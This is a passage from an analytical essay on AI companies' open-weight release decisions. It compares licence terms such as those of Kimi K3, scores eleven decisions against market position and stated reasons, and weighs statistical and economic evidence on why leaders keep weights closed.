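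- **Kimi K2** requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.
- **Qwen3.8-Max** requires a separate licence from companies that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $50 million in 12 months.
- **Kimi K3** requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models, once they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months.
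- **MiniMax M2.7** is free only for personal, non-profit and research use, according to BestHub.

OpenAI could release gpt-oss without conditions because it makes its money from stronger models. DeepSeek put no conditions on R1, its best model at the time, which fits Liang's claim that he doesn't fear other companies hosting its models. Meta's limit affected only a handful of very large competitors.

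Moonshot's terms changed the most. It asked large users of K2 to credit the company, but now asks companies that host K3 for others to make a deal with it. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold for needing a deal "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to get a share of their revenue. Companies can still run K3 for their own use without paying. BestHub gives a similar reason for MiniMax's terms, reporting that Chinese cloud companies had been selling cheap coding subscriptions based on other developers' open models.

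Moonshot took on a political risk in exchange for this income. Interconnected points out that a host could previously download a Kimi model without a contract, and that American courts might have treated the download as an exchange of information that the government could not easily prohibit. A host that signs an agreement with Moonshot is plainly doing business with a Chinese company, and sanctions could stop that.

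The licence also did not keep K3's price up for long. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven hosts on OpenRouter, most charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By 21 November, OpenRouter's *Kimi K3 (nitro)* listed 20 hosts, one of which charged $1.85 and $9.50. The workload in the K2.6 example would cost $900 at Moonshot's launch price and about $563 at that host.

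### Two explanations and eleven decisions

If market position explains what companies release, a company whose best model trails the market leader's would release the weights, and a company in the lead would keep its best model's weights private. When a company's position changed, its policy would change too, and its leaders would give new reasons for it.

If a company's stated reason explains its release decisions, the company should follow that reason even when doing so costs money. The reason should account for the weights the company keeps private as well as those it publishes. Where a company gave no reason for a decision, the fairest test is to compare the decision with the last reason its executives gave.

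| Decision | Stated reason | Market position | Released | Kept | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, February 2019 | Misuse | Briefly ahead | A small version, then larger ones in stages | The full model, until November | Both |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | Competition and safety | Ahead | Paid access | Weights and methods | Both |
| Baidu, ERNIE, April 2024 | Closed models earn money and work better | Behind | Paid access | Weights | Reason |
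| Meta, Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Independence from other companies | Just behind | Weights of its best model | Training data | Both |
| DeepSeek, R1, January 2025 | Research culture and the team's pride | Just behind | Weights of its best model | Training data | Both |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Wide access and democratic values | Among the leaders | Weights of two weaker models | o3 and GPT-5 | Position; reason in part |
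| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | None found; in January, AI should not belong to a few companies | Behind | Paid access | Weights | Neither |
| Meta, Muse Spark, April 2026 | Earlier warning that superintelligence needs care | Behind in coding and agents | Access through Meta | Weights | Neither |
| Anthropic, Claude, July 2026 | Nobody can recall or monitor weights | Ahead | Paid access | Weights | Both |
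| Moonshot, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Wide availability and faster progress towards AGI | Third on a leading index | Weights and software tools | Larger hosts' right to resell freely | Both |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2, October 2026 | Spreading power | Behind | Weights of its most advanced model | Some commercial rights | Both |

Market position fits eight of the eleven decisions but not the other three. The stated reasons also fit eight, partly fit one and don't fit two. These totals are weak evidence, because the decisions are well-documented cases, not a random sample, and someone else might score one or two differently. Seven decisions fit both explanations, so they don't help distinguish between them.

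In all three cases where market position failed to predict a company's decision, the company was behind but kept its model private. No company published its best model while it was clearly ahead. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 only after other developers had released larger models. Companies therefore seem to keep their best models closed when they lead, but they don't always publish them when they trail.

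### A statistical test and its rival reading

The best statistical evidence comes from *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), which compared the scores of 86 language models on MMLU, a general knowledge test marked out of 100, with that of the best open model available at the time of each model. For every 10 points a model scored above the best open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly.

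Habibi also found that a model's own score had almost no effect once he accounted for its lead. This result doesn't rule out safety as a motive, even though Amodei and Sutskever both stress how capable a model is. Someone worried about marginal risk would also care about the lead, so caution and greed could produce the same pattern.

Habibi's result is a correlation, and the paper appeared two days after R1, so it does not cover later Chinese releases. R1 and K3 do not fit the pattern well. Each was clearly better than earlier open models, so by Habibi's measure its developer had more reason than usual to keep it private. Both fit the simpler idea that companies publish weights when they trail the leading closed models. Which comparison matters probably depends on which customers a company wants. Moonshot wanted customers who could otherwise buy Claude or GPT, and a lead over other open models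 was not enough to win them.

### Why large companies close and start-ups publish

Economists have mostly expected large companies to publish their models more often than small ones. In Habibi's data, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish a model than other for-profit developers. A developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) predicted that start-ups would rarely publish, because "for small companies, the model itself is all they have".

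DeepSeek and Moonshot released the weights of their best models even though they have little else to sell. The three companies that kept models closed while trailing competitors, Baidu, Alibaba and Meta, all have large businesses outside AI models.

One likely reason is that a start-up needs attention more than a large company does. Interconnected says that almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers discovered its open models. Alibaba can sell its existing cloud customers a closed model that is only second best. Start-ups also have more to fear from another company's free model. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, as K3 launched, Zhipu's shares fell 35.1 per cent and MiniMax's 17.1 per cent, but Alibaba's only 0.7 per cent. Taboga warns that other news also moved prices that week.

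A company can also change what it releases without changing its views. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a developer, a customer that adapts the developer's AI for its own users, and a competitor that arrives later. Openness makes adaptation cheaper for the customer, who then uses the AI more. But some of what the developer publishes makes it easier to switch to the competitor. Meanwhile, the customer gains experience that is useful only with the first developer's AI.

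The best policy depends on how much that experience ties the customer down:

- If it does so only weakly, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer opens fully and charges a high price while it can.
- If keeping the customer is possible but difficult, the developer restricts openness and keeps the price high.
- If the tie is strong, the developer cuts the price and opens up again, though not completely.

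Xu and colleagues assume that the developer collects a fee no matter how open its model is, so their result applies better to a cloud company than to one that gives away its weights. The result may help explain Alibaba's changes of course in 2026. The lower price of Qwen4-Max and the promise of smaller open versions resemble the third policy, though there is no evidence that Alibaba reasoned this way.

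Meta's changes give more support to the idea that companies' stated reasons follow their business interests. Meta began selling access to its models, which undercut Zuckerberg's 2024 case, and he then made concentrated power his main argument. But Meta later published its most advanced model, which a purely commercial policy might have prevented because Meta had an API business to protect.

### The companies that did not change

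DeepSeek's releases fit Liang's reasons well, but they also fit the sceptic's account, since DeepSeek has always trailed the American leaders. If DeepSeek took a clear lead and still published its strongest model, the sceptic would be wrong about the company. Liang's hedged promise of May 2026 leaves him room to withhold that model.

OpenAI's decisions look more commercial. Safety can explain why it tested gpt-oss for longer, but not why it kept o3's weights closed, since it had rated o3 below its own threshold for high biological risk. Wide access is as good a reason to publish a better model as a small one that runs on a laptop. The simplest explanation for keeping o3 closed is that OpenAI sold access to it. Chris Lehane's argument that closed models protect America's strategic advantage could also explain that decision, so the table lists the stated reason as a partial fit.

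Anthropic has consistently kept its model weights private. In 2023 its models were weaker than GPT-4, and a sceptic might have expected it to publish them to win developers, as Meta did with Llama. Its decision not to is evidence of Amodei's sincerity, but only modest evidence, because those models still beat the open ones and Anthropic could charge for their better performance. His reasons also don't explain why Anthropic has kept older and weaker Claude models private. An outdated Claude that adds nothing to what people can already download seems to be the kind of open model he calls a public good. He has never promised to publish one, but commercial interest explains keeping the old models private better than danger does.

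The question barely applies to Nvidia, which sells chips to all sides and gains whoever leads. Nvidia also publishes its own Nemotron models, some with training data and recipes. AI World counts more than 600 public repositories from Nvidia in a year, the most of any contributor. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so users of open models could become its main customers. Jensen Huang's record can't show whether he would defend openness if it reduced chip sales, because so far openness appears to have increased them. Investors feared after R1 that cheaper models would need fewer chips, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in spring 2025 to $82 billion in spring 2026.

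### Why a self-serving reason can still be true

We can use an executive's motive to judge how far to trust the executive, but not whether the argument is right. Nobody can recall published weights, regardless of what Amodei earns from private ones. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model keeps its data in the building, even if Huang's company sold it the chips.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Anthropic would warn about open weights whether they were dangerous or harmless, because the warning helps its business either way. A listener who hears the warning should then be exactly as worried as before, not less worried because Anthropic profits. The listener needs evidence that does not depend on Anthropic, such as government tests of what open models can do.

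Sometimes a stated reason serves a company because it is true. If businesses had no reason to fear losing access to a closed model, few would take on the trouble and expense of running an open one. The order that cut off Claude Fable 5 gave them a reason to fear this, and sellers of open models and chips benefited. People also choose employers and found companies partly because of what they already believe. Amodei, for example, was cautious about GPT-2 before Anthropic existed.

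Three statements support the market-position explanation. Sutskever admitted that safety was not yet the main reason for secrecy, Kai-Fu Lee said that Chinese companies share because they can't win with closed models, and Tang Jie warned against mistaking open-model success for parity. These statements are better evidence than self-serving ones because they hurt the speakers' own cases.
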